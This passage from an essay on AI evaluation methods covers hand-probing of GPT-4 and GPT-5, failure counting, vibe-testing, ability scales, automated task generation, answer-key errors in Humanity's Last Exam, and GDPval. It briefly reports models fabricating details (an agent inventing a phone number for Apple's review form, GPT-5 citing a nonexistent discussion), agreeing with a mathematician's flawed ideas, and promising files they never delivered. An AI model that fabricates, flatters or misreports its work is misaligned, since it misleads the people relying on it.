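There was also no protocol for when to reword a question, when to stop or what counted as success. Much therefore depended on the examiner's impressions, and people readily see a mind behind fluent text. Users in the 1960s did this with ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychoanalyst by replying automatically to keywords.

Outsiders could not repeat the work either. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Eisenstein that it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had tested or how OpenAI had trained it. Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful, so failures by the public model did not refute the team's results. Gary Marcus argued in Communications of the ACM that nobody could test the paper's central claim without the training data. Microsoft had also invested $13 billion in OpenAI, which is a reason to want to see the examples the paper left out,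 though it does not make the published ones false. Talia Ringer of the University of Illinois said in Siebel School's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that the paper described interesting phenomena but then made claims that went much too far, which seems fair. The unicorn is good evidence that GPT-4 could edit a drawing it could not see, but a list of successes cannot establish general intelligence, which is a matter of range and consistency.

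The best argument for exploring a model by hand is that a benchmark measures only what its makers thought to include. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) add, in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, that measuring average performance requires large samples, but a few closely studied runs can reveal the best a model can do. Even one success can be a useful warning, because an ability that appears only under favourable conditions today may soon be widespread.

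In their own trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded. The trial cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went on writing and submitting the app. People stepped in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of its login details. The researchers read the logs and found that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form. The published app also had a sound switch that did nothing. A test that recorded only whether Apple accepted the app would have missed both faults. The researchers accept that such trials cannot rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents.

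### Scientists' own accounts

By late 2025 scientists were writing similar reports about their own research. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) collects about a dozen cases, including four new results in mathematics. Seven of the 14 authors worked at OpenAI, so the objection about commercial interest applies again. But the collection is more informative than the 2023 paper in one respect, because it describes what the human contributed to each case and includes transcripts where possible.

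In one case, the physicist Alex Lupsasca had worked out the hidden symmetries of an equation for waves around a rotating black hole, in a paper that GPT-5 Pro had no access to. When asked for the symmetries, the model reasoned for five minutes and wrongly answered that there were none of interest. Lupsasca opened a new session, posed a simpler version without the black hole, and then repeated the original question. The model found all the symmetries. An examiner who had stopped after the first answer would have reported that the model could not find them. Lupsasca knew that the first answer was wrong and had a good idea of which easier problem would help, but someone who did not know the answer might well have believed the model.

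Experts can also judge a proof correctly and still be wrong about whether it is new. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 a question about codes that had interested them for years. It gave several faulty arguments, one citing an online discussion that did not exist, before producing an elegant and correct proof. They later learned that the same proof had appeared in a paper almost three years earlier. OpenAI made a more public mistake of this kind in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The company's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when it had found solutions in the existing literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he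 did not know of a solution.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers gave a more modest account in the GPT-5 collection. A proof that GPT-5 wrote in 22 seconds saved an estimated one to three hours, and GPT-5 Pro quickly found the flaws in several of Gowers's ideas for another problem. When Gowers offered vaguer ideas, the models tended to agree and supply arguments that failed when checked. These observations are useful to other mathematicians, and a benchmark score could not have provided them. But the hours saved are a guess, and such accounts quickly become outdated. Gowers thought that models were not yet likely to come up with the main idea for solving a difficult problem. Six months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture by a method so novel that, according to Liu, many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a top journal.

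Liu also helped to build AI systems for mathematics, and compares them with the models available on their own. Liu's systems do better in all six cases listed in the summary. Liu says that these results are selected and that the notes are biased, but readers still cannot tell how often the systems fail.

### Counting the failures

To interpret a list of successes, readers need to know how many attempts it came from. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a study in which an AI system and human experts went through 700 Erdős problems marked as open. They counted 13 as addressed, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature, which left five that seemed new, or 0.7% of the total. The system dates from early 2026, and later ones are much stronger.

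Companies often leave failed attempts out of their reports. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten new results and gave the cost of the computation that found the solutions. The programmer Simon Willison noted in a blog post that it did not give the number of failed attempts (Willison, 2026).

OpenAI was more open in October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI said it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. That is about nine groups for every 100 problems, but it isn't a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant and, as Liu notes, about half were unverified at release. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, in Infobae's *OpenAI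 publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems as well. Mathematicians could then see which kinds of problem the model fails to solve. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) points out that the release could also help OpenAI's planned stock market launch.

Results are easier to interpret when outsiders choose the problems in advance. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten problems from their current research in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI thought after expert review that at least five were likely to be correct, while one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong. *FrontierMath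 Erdős* (2026) also names its problems in advance. It selects the open Erdős problems that look hardest and most interesting, because many of those AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques.

### Private questions and "vibe-testing"

Most exploration is never published. People try each new model on their own tasks and form an impression, which is called vibe-testing. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical users. Of the respondents, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had come across one that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Many compared answers side by side, and some reused a personal set of test questions.

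Private questions are less likely to leak than public benchmarks, but testers usually have to type them into a company's system, and the company may later train on them. In 2023, Marcus relayed a report that OpenAI had begun training on users' experiments. Other people can't check private questions or how the answers were marked, and the tester usually knows which model wrote which answer.

Itzhak and colleagues studied 40 public comparisons of models and defined vibe-testing as adapting both the task and the criteria for judging answers to one's own needs. They then automated it for programming. Their system takes a short description of a user and rewrites standard programming problems as that user might ask them. If only one of two models solves a problem, that model wins. Otherwise, AI judges decide which answer suits the user better.

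For an imaginary beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B on only 3% of the original problems but on 77% of the rewritten ones. With a neutral rewording, it won on 6%. For an advanced developer, GPT-5.1 won on 91% of the original problems and 58% of the rewritten ones. GPT-5.1 probably did poorly for the beginner on the original problems because it tended to give short solutions by default, while GPT-OSS-20B explained more, as a tutor would. GPT-5.1 could adapt once the request made clear that a beginner was asking.

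The size of this change is uncertain, though. Two of the three AI judges were the competing models. Six graduate students agreed with the AI judges on 89% of the comparisons they checked for problems with the original wording, but agreement was low on the rewritten problems, where the preferred model changed, and the sample was small.

### Turning an anecdote into evidence

Another case in the GPT-5 collection comes close to a proper test. Gradient descent finds the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. Its step size is η, and L measures how quickly the function's slope can change. A recent paper studied which step sizes guarantee that each step lowers a smooth, bowl-shaped function by no more than the step before. The first version proved that this always holds for η up to 1/L and can fail above 1.75/L. The second version proved that it always holds up to 1.75/L.

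In August 2025 Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked it to improve the condition. In under 18 minutes it produced a proof for η up to 1.5/L, two thirds of the way to the best possible result. The proof shows that the drop at one step exceeds the next drop by at least

(1.5/L − η) × ‖Δ‖²,

where Δ is the change in the slope between the two steps. A square is never negative, so the claim holds whenever η is at most 1.5/L.

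Bubeck checked the proof, and other mathematicians can check it too. The paper was too recent to be in the training data, the model's written reasoning showed no web search, and its proof differed from the one in the paper's second version. This is strong evidence that GPT-5 Pro could improve the result once. But at the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate from about 3% to 100%.

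Bubeck says that this was the first paper he tried, so he did not pick his best result from several papers. But other people may have tried the same thing and not reported their failures. If 50 people each tried one paper and the model succeeded one time in ten, about five of them could truthfully report success at the first attempt. The request also hinted that an improvement existed. Bubeck estimated that most experts would have needed a few days, but no experts were timed to check this.

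To find out how often the model can do this, a researcher could fix the tasks in advance. The researcher could choose 30 papers, all too recent to be in the training data, whose second versions improve a result from the first version. The researcher could then add ten papers whose original results are already the best possible, to test whether the model invents improvements when none exist. Before running the test, the researcher would deposit the list, the exact request, the time limit and the definition of success with a third party.

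The researcher would then report every attempt, including crashes and any human help. If the model made a valid improvement to 9 of the 30 papers, its success rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 50%. Running the model several times on each paper, each time in a new session, would show how much its results depend on luck. A second mathematician with no ties to the developer would mark the proofs without seeing the first examiner's marks or knowing which papers were the ten controls. If the two disagreed about a proof, they could look for the faulty line.

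Bubeck's original paper would have to stay off the list, because everyone already knows that GPT-5 Pro improved its result.

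## Systematic tests across many abilities

A test on 30 papers would measure one skill, improving a published mathematical result. To learn how broad a model's abilities are, researchers need questions from many fields with answers they can check. Later tests followed the pattern of two projects from 2022, BIG-bench and HELM. BIG-bench, the collection whose hidden code GPT-4 could reproduce, drew its tasks from several hundred researchers. HELM, a project at Stanford University, ran many models on the same tasks under the same conditions. It measured more than accuracy, including whether a model's confidence matched its results and whether typing errors in a question made its answers worse. Both projects covered a much wider range of tasks than earlier tests, but an average over such different tasks is hard to connect to any particular ability.

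### What a score is supposed to measure

Bean and colleagues examined whether each of 445 benchmarks measures the ability it claims to (its construct validity), and found faults in the definitions, tasks and scoring. Around half set out to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, without a clear and agreed definition. Only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so some of the published differences may be due to chance.

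The link between the task and the ability can also be weak. A model that fails a maths word problem may be bad at reading or at arithmetic, because the problem tests both. Bean and colleagues warn that weak links can misdirect research and policy, and they offer a checklist for building new benchmarks. Interpreting existing scores still requires someone to work out what each question demands.

### Rating the demands of each question

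DeepSeek-R1 averages 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. This average doesn't help predict which problems the model will miss or how it will do on a different test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with two sets of numbers, one for the abilities a question requires and one for the abilities a model has.

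Eleven of the 18 scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above, with a written description and three examples for each level. For example, one classic puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. In it, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. A nineteenth number records the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

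The scale for length accounts for a common way of making tests harder, which is to make them longer. An exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only when all ten are right is harder than a single addition, but it does not require better arithmetic. Without this scale, a model that sometimes makes a mistake on the exercise would seem to lack mathematical ability.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Five people rated a sample and then worked towards a consensus, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for these levels. The stronger check is whether the ratings predict which questions a model will get right.

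Measuring a model's ability takes several steps. For knowledge of natural science, the researchers first sort the questions by their level on that scale. At each level, they keep only the questions whose other demands are no higher, so that a failure is less likely to come from difficult logic or an unusually long text. They then calculate the share of questions the model answers correctly at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve, which we can write as

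p(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a))),

where d is the level of demand, k is the steepness of the curve and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If k were 1, it would answer about 91% of the questions at level 2 and 33% at level 5.

The mix of questions affects this estimate much less than it affects an average score. Llama correctly answered 62% of the questions used for its natural science curve. If a test-maker added hundreds of copies of each of the 699 level-5 questions, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its curve and its estimated ability of 4.3 would stay the same. The estimate also does not depend on which other models take the test, unlike estimates from the statistical methods that psychologists often use for exams.

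The ratings showed clear mismatches between what benchmarks are meant to measure and what they demand. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also demanded considerable ability on nearly every other scale. Three tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. Among the 15 models, the larger ones were better mainly in knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step were better at logic and quantities. They also seemed better at understanding other minds, but that finding rests on only about 300 questions.

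Zhou and colleagues gave the 19 numbers for each question to a simple statistical program, which estimated a model's chance of answering correctly. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance about 84% of the time on familiar tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% on new tasks and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions also reached 84% on familiar tasks, but only 79% on new ones, and it needed 300 hours of computing on a graphics chip, compared with four seconds for the simple program.

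These results are good evidence that the ratings capture something real about difficulty. They are less useful to someone with an unfamiliar task, because the program still puts one pair in four in the wrong order on new benchmarks. The question set is also too easy for current models. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, answered 84% of it correctly, and the best models often succeeded even at level 5. Estimates of abilities above 5 therefore depend on the shape of the fitted curve, which is fitted partly to an artificial point of zero success at level 20 that has as much weight as all the real data. The scales have room for harder questions, but these would need to be written, and GPT-4o may not be able to rate questions that it can't answer. *Scales++* (2025), a later project, uses 16 of the scales for the more modest purpose of choosing small sets of questions to make testing cheaper.

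### Letting one model test another

Zhou and colleagues took their questions from existing benchmarks, so they could test only what earlier test-makers had thought to ask about. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) instead uses one model, the "scientist", to invent tasks for another, the "subject". This resembles an expert exploring a model by hand, but it can run thousands of times.

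The scientist starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, it receives a random sample of the archive and proposes a new type of task, written as a short computer program. The program contains examples, instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers. Tasks with one correct answer are scored automatically, and GPT-4o judges the others. The scientist then reviews its own proposal for errors and adjusts the difficulty to the subject. If the proposal is too similar to tasks in the archive, the scientist discards it. Otherwise, the subject attempts the task several times, and the system records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds or a failure if it consistently fails.

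With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. They ranged from Sudoku and debugging to legal interpretation. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that Lu and colleagues could not find online. But when asked to reverse the words of a sentence about a fox and a dog, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat", it did not replace "dog".

Lu and colleagues asked online survey participants to check the tasks and the scoring. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Compared with their scoring, GPT-4o's had an F1 of 0.86. F1 combines the share of answers passed by GPT-4o that were correct with the share of correct answers that it passed, and a perfect score is 1. Like raw agreement, F1 is hard to interpret without the pass rate, because a judge that passes every answer also gets 0.86 if 75% of the answers are correct.

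GPT-4o was slightly more lenient than the participants, and agreement was lower on the tasks they found very difficult. The participants may have misjudged those tasks too, so the disagreement does not show who was wrong. One of the successes in the paper illustrates the problem. The task describes the front, side and top views of an object and asks what it is. GPT-4o called it a square pyramid three units high, with a total height of five units. Both numbers can be right only if the pyramid sits on a block two units high, which the answer never mentions. The views in the task don't fully agree either, so it is hard to say what a correct answer would be.

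The choice of scientist also affects the results. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 generated the tasks, it produced 2,873 new ones, many of them more abstract, such as designing a language for creatures that communicate by echoes. The success rate therefore depends partly on the kinds of task the scientist tends to propose. Even after 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o as scientist, about a fifth of its proposals were still new, so the archive was far from covering everything GPT-4o could do. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists and running the method alongside existing tests. It seems most useful for finding possible weaknesses for people to investigate, since a person can check a single failure much more easily than an overall score.

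### An exam made of questions that models missed

Humanity's Last Exam relies on human experts to write the hardest questions they can. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI organised it. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how they built it. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the 2,500 public questions, which cover more than 100 subjects, and 41% of the questions are in mathematics. The organisers banned open-ended questions. Every question is multiple choice or has a short answer, so a computer can grade it.

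Before submitting a question, each author had to try it on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Human reviewers then refined the remaining questions and chose which to include. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

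This procedure kept early scores low by design. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 8.0%, but scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 25.3% in 2025, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3 by February 2026. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score, about 53%, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*.

But many of the official answers are wrong. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents to search scientific literature, checked the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology with one of its agents and human experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. For the other 20%, the verdict depended on interpretation.

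The organisers' own estimates are lower. After an audit with students from leading American universities, they put the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole public set. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions gave about 18%, but the figure rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's figure seems to come from how much evidence each review required to flag a question. The organisers let several reviewers discuss a question and gave its author a chance to respond. This can prevent a correct answer based on unpublished laboratory experience from being rejected, but it can also give a persistent author too much influence. Both groups had an interest in the result, since the organisers had a reputation to protect and FutureHouse was demonstrating a tool.

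*HLE-Verified*, from Alibaba, provides a third estimate. Its reviewers accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions affected only the worked solution, which plays no part in scoring, so fewer than 1,143 answers were corrected. The models' scores allow a better estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points on all text questions, and 38 points on those where the reviewers had changed the question or its answer. Since the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the text questions, though some of these changes only corrected notation.

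One corrected question concerns a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asks how often a drafted word would be accepted if the two models were identical. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. The theoretical rate is exactly 100%, but a model that gave that answer would have lost the point.

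Wrong answer keys can also make models look overconfident. On the changed questions, a measure of the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. But Alibaba's reviewers used answers from several leading models to help find faulty questions, with human experts making the final decisions. The reviewers were more likely to notice a key that differed from the models' answers than one that contained the same mistake, so some of the improvement may come from how they looked for errors.

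The selection rule helps explain why there were so many errors. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions, or 19%, passed. If each attempt was a separate question, 3% had wrong official answers, and all of those passed, they would make up 3/19, or about 16%, of the surviving questions. A modest error rate, even among careful question writers, would therefore be enough to produce the organisers' own estimate.

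Reviewers could have removed many of these questions, but the organisers did not expect them to verify each solution in full. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question. The prizes rewarded questions that the models failed, so question writers had little reason to check their own answers for mistakes when a model gave a different one.

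These errors matter more as scores rise. If 15.4% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answered everything correctly would score about 85%. Claude Fable 5's 53% would then correspond to about 63% on the questions with correct official answers, assuming it never matched a wrong official answer. A score well above 85% would be reason to suspect that the model had seen the official answers.

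### Right once and right every time

A model that can answer half of these questions may still miscount the mugs in a picture. Google DeepMind released a test of such simple tasks in November 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) call the most a model can do its "ceiling" and the level it reaches every time its "floor". They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure only the ceiling.

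The researchers began by collecting simple mistakes by AI models that people had shared on social media. From a pilot set of 500 questions, they identified 23 basic skills and wrote new questions for each one. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four tries. Each question also had to be easy to explain and easy for people to solve without special knowledge, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd. The finished exam has 544 questions covering 20 skills, arranged in 136 families of four closely related questions. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word.

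Suppose a model tries a question four times and gets it right three times. Its average score is 75%, but it scores 100% if one correct answer is enough and 0% if every answer must be correct. Companies can choose whichever figure suits them, so readers need to know which one a report uses.

The five best of the 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. Each scored 100% when one success per family of questions was enough. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the questions in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. For the weakest model, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was 80.1 percentage points.

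Each family has four questions, each tried four times, so a perfect result requires 16 correct answers. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right in 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of families. The leading models did much better, so their errors must be concentrated in a few families. With an overall error rate of 3% and errors in about 14% of families, they would be wrong about a fifth of the time in those families. They usually answer correctly even there, so a single demonstration can easily miss the problem.

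Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with these questions than with text, probably because further reasoning can't recover a detail the model has misread in the picture.

The selection rule affects this exam too. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, so the results overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. The rule also puts the five models used for selection at a disadvantage compared with other models. But wrong official answers should be much rarer than in Humanity's Last Exam, since almost anyone can check an answer such as the colour of a letter.

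Small error rates become serious when a job has many steps that must all be right. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ, where p is the chance of success at each step.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 54% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

A seemingly small benchmark improvement, from 97% to 99%, raises the chance of finishing a 100-step job from 5% to 37%. In real jobs the chance is often higher, because an agent or a person can notice a mistake and repeat the step, but it can also be lower if an early mistake spoils everything that follows.

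An agent's test results can vary considerably from run to run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet five times on each of 87 tasks. The agent completed 24 tasks (28%) at least once but only 12 (14%) every time, and its average success rate over all the runs was 19%. Even turning off the deliberate randomness in a model's answers does not make them fully repeatable. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) did this with four models on 902 maths problems, each worded in several ways, and 1.2% to 2.3% of the results still changed when the researchers repeated the test.

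A stronger model may improve more in how consistently it solves problems than in how many it can solve at all. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, diagnose faults in computer systems, with three attempts at each case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 points higher with Sol, but the share solved on some attempts and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. Counting only the best of three attempts would have largely hidden this second improvement. With Luna, one agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three passes over the same cases, so a comparison based on a single pass could easily have ranked the wrong method first.

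## Professionals comparing AI and human work without knowing which is which

Most office work can't be marked right or wrong, so researchers have asked people in the relevant occupation to compare a model's work with a colleague's. In a blind comparison, the judges aren't told who produced which piece, because people who know that a report came from a machine may mark it down for that reason or be too easily impressed by it.

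### How OpenAI chose the tasks and the graders

OpenAI's GDPval is a large test of this kind. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each. GPT-4o classified the tasks on each occupation's official list, and an occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting for factors such as importance and frequency. This produced 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors, which together earn about $3 trillion a year.

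The experts who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in the occupation, and 14 on average. They had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished work a professional produced for it. At least three people reviewed every task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation.

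OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and used them to grade models. Half of these tasks take a professional five hours or more. In one example, shown on Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 conference poster *GDPval*, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write an illustrated guide to handling reservations. A grader can check whether the guide includes every step in the reference file, but has to use judgement to decide whether it is easy to follow and looks professional.

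For each comparison, an expert in the occupation read the request and the files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, and explained the ranking in writing. This took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with the human deliverable. There were therefore nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. At an hour each, testing one model takes about a year of one person's full-time work. Even so, the standard error of a model's win rate is between 1 and 3.4 percentage points, depending on how much the nine verdicts on the same task vary, so a gap of two or three points between models may be due to chance.

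### What the experts preferred

Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, came first in 2025. Experts rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as the human's or better. OpenAI's models had win rates from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the results, so its decision to publish a test that a competitor won is reassuring.

Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the experts' written explanations by type. Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok lost most often because they did not fully follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised files but did not deliver them, or ignored the reference data. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. It had the fewest problems with instructions, and it and Grok had the fewest with accuracy. Claude was best at layout and appearance, and led on every type of file except plain text.

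Claude's lead over GPT-5 therefore came partly from how its work looked. In a follow-up experiment, OpenAI told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting. More than half of its PDFs had previously had stray black squares, and these disappeared. The share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The new instructions also told the model to check that its work was correct, which may explain some of the increase in its win rate.

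Experts who judge a piece of work after reading it for an hour probably give its appearance more weight than they would after using it for a month. They notice a formatting fault such as a black square at once, but a wrong assumption in a spreadsheet may not come to light until someone has used it for some time. Formatting is still a legitimate part of professional work, and a client may well reject slides with the text cut off.

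### What 71% agreement means

To measure agreement, OpenAI gives a verdict a score of 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is

1 − |difference between the scores|.

Agreement between two verdicts counts as 1 if they are identical, 0.5 if only one is a tie, and 0 if they are opposite. On this measure, agreement between two experts averaged 70.8%. OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5, whose agreement with the experts was 65.7%.

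These figures should be corrected for chance agreement. Suppose the model wins 40% of comparisons, ties 10% and loses 50%. Two graders who gave verdicts at random in those proportions would contradict each other 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 40% of the time. In another 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, only one of them would call a tie, which counts as half a disagreement. Their expected agreement is 1 − 0.40 − 0.09 = 51%. The experts' agreement beyond chance is then (0.708 − 0.51) / 0.49, or about 0.40, and the automated grader's is about 0.30.

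Even these values may be too high, because OpenAI's averages include weak models that lost most of their comparisons. With 25% wins, 10% ties and 65% losses, chance agreement rises to about 58% and both values fall, as the table shows. Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can both correct for chance agreement when scores are ordered, as they are here. The ordering is therefore not a strong reason to leave out a correction, though Patwardhan and colleagues say it makes Cohen's kappa and similar statistics less directly applicable.

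| | Two experts | Expert and automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| Reported agreement | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| Beyond chance, if models win 40% and tie 10% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Beyond chance, if models win 25% and tie 10% | 0.30 | 0.17 |

If we ignore ties and assume one true verdict, equally good experts and independent errors, the earlier formula for accuracy gives about 82% for an expert. The automated grader's accuracy, q, follows from

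0.822q + 0.178(1 − q) = 0.657,

which gives about 74%. On these assumptions, the five-point gap in agreement means that the automated grader makes about 26 mistakes per 100 comparisons and an expert about 18. Experts who share a taste for handsome documents would be less accurate than this.

Random mistakes also pull every win rate towards 50%. If experts chose the wrong deliverable 18% of the time, win rates would range only from 18%, for a model whose work was always worse, to 82%, for one whose work was always better. Averaging nine verdicts per task makes the result more stable but does not remove this effect. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, which is below this range, so experts probably make fewer mistakes when the model's work is clearly worse.

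OpenAI found the highest agreement on the weakest models, whose work is easiest to tell from a professional's. Chance agreement explains part of this, but the rest is a problem for the method. As models improve, their work gets closer in quality to a professional's, so experts' verdicts become less consistent when the outcome is most interesting.

### When style reveals the author

OpenAI removed the models' names from the file names, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that experts may still have recognised where the work came from. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The researchers left the style alone because they wanted to judge each model's work as it was. This is reasonable, since a rewritten report is not quite the model's own, but experts who recognise a model's style are no longer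 judging blind.

Experts who recognise the model's work might mark it down if they dislike AI, or mark it up if they are enthusiastic about it. This bias could also change as professionals become more familiar with how models write, and a change in their attitudes could then be mistaken for a change in the models. Future studies could ask each expert, after giving a verdict, to guess which deliverable was the human's. If the guesses were right only about half the time, the blinding would have worked. A higher success rate would be harder to interpret, because some experts would assume that the worse deliverable came from the model.

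The automated grader agreed with experts less on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. The grader also has no internet access, can run only one programming language, and processes sounds other than speech poorly, so OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks. OpenAI calls the grader experimental and does not consider it a full substitute for experts.

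### What a win rate leaves out

GDPval tasks are much tidier than most jobs. Each request contains all the necessary context, and the model gets one attempt and cannot ask questions. OpenAI left out tasks that depend on conversations with other people, extensive unwritten knowledge or proprietary software. To test the effect of giving less context, it cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find data in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5's results got worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude that even very high scores would mean that professionals could delegate more tasks, not that AI could do their whole jobs.

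A win rate also counts all losses equally. OpenAI asked other experts to review a sample of GPT-5's losses, and they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. This includes about 3% rated catastrophic, a category that covers wrong diagnoses, advice to commit fraud and insults to customers. In another 23%, they disagreed with the first expert and thought the model's work was better. The remaining 48% or so were usable but weaker than the human's work.

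If GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, catastrophic failures made up about 1.8% of all its work, or one deliverable in 55. OpenAI estimates that a professional's time on one of the graded tasks costs $361 on average. If each uncaught catastrophic failure cost $20,000, these failures would add an average of $360 per task and cancel the saving from using GPT-5. Its win rate would be the same if those deliverables had lost only for being untidy. The experts re-examined only the losses, so the count misses any serious errors in deliverables that won, and there is no comparable figure for the human professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates ignore catastrophic mistakes.

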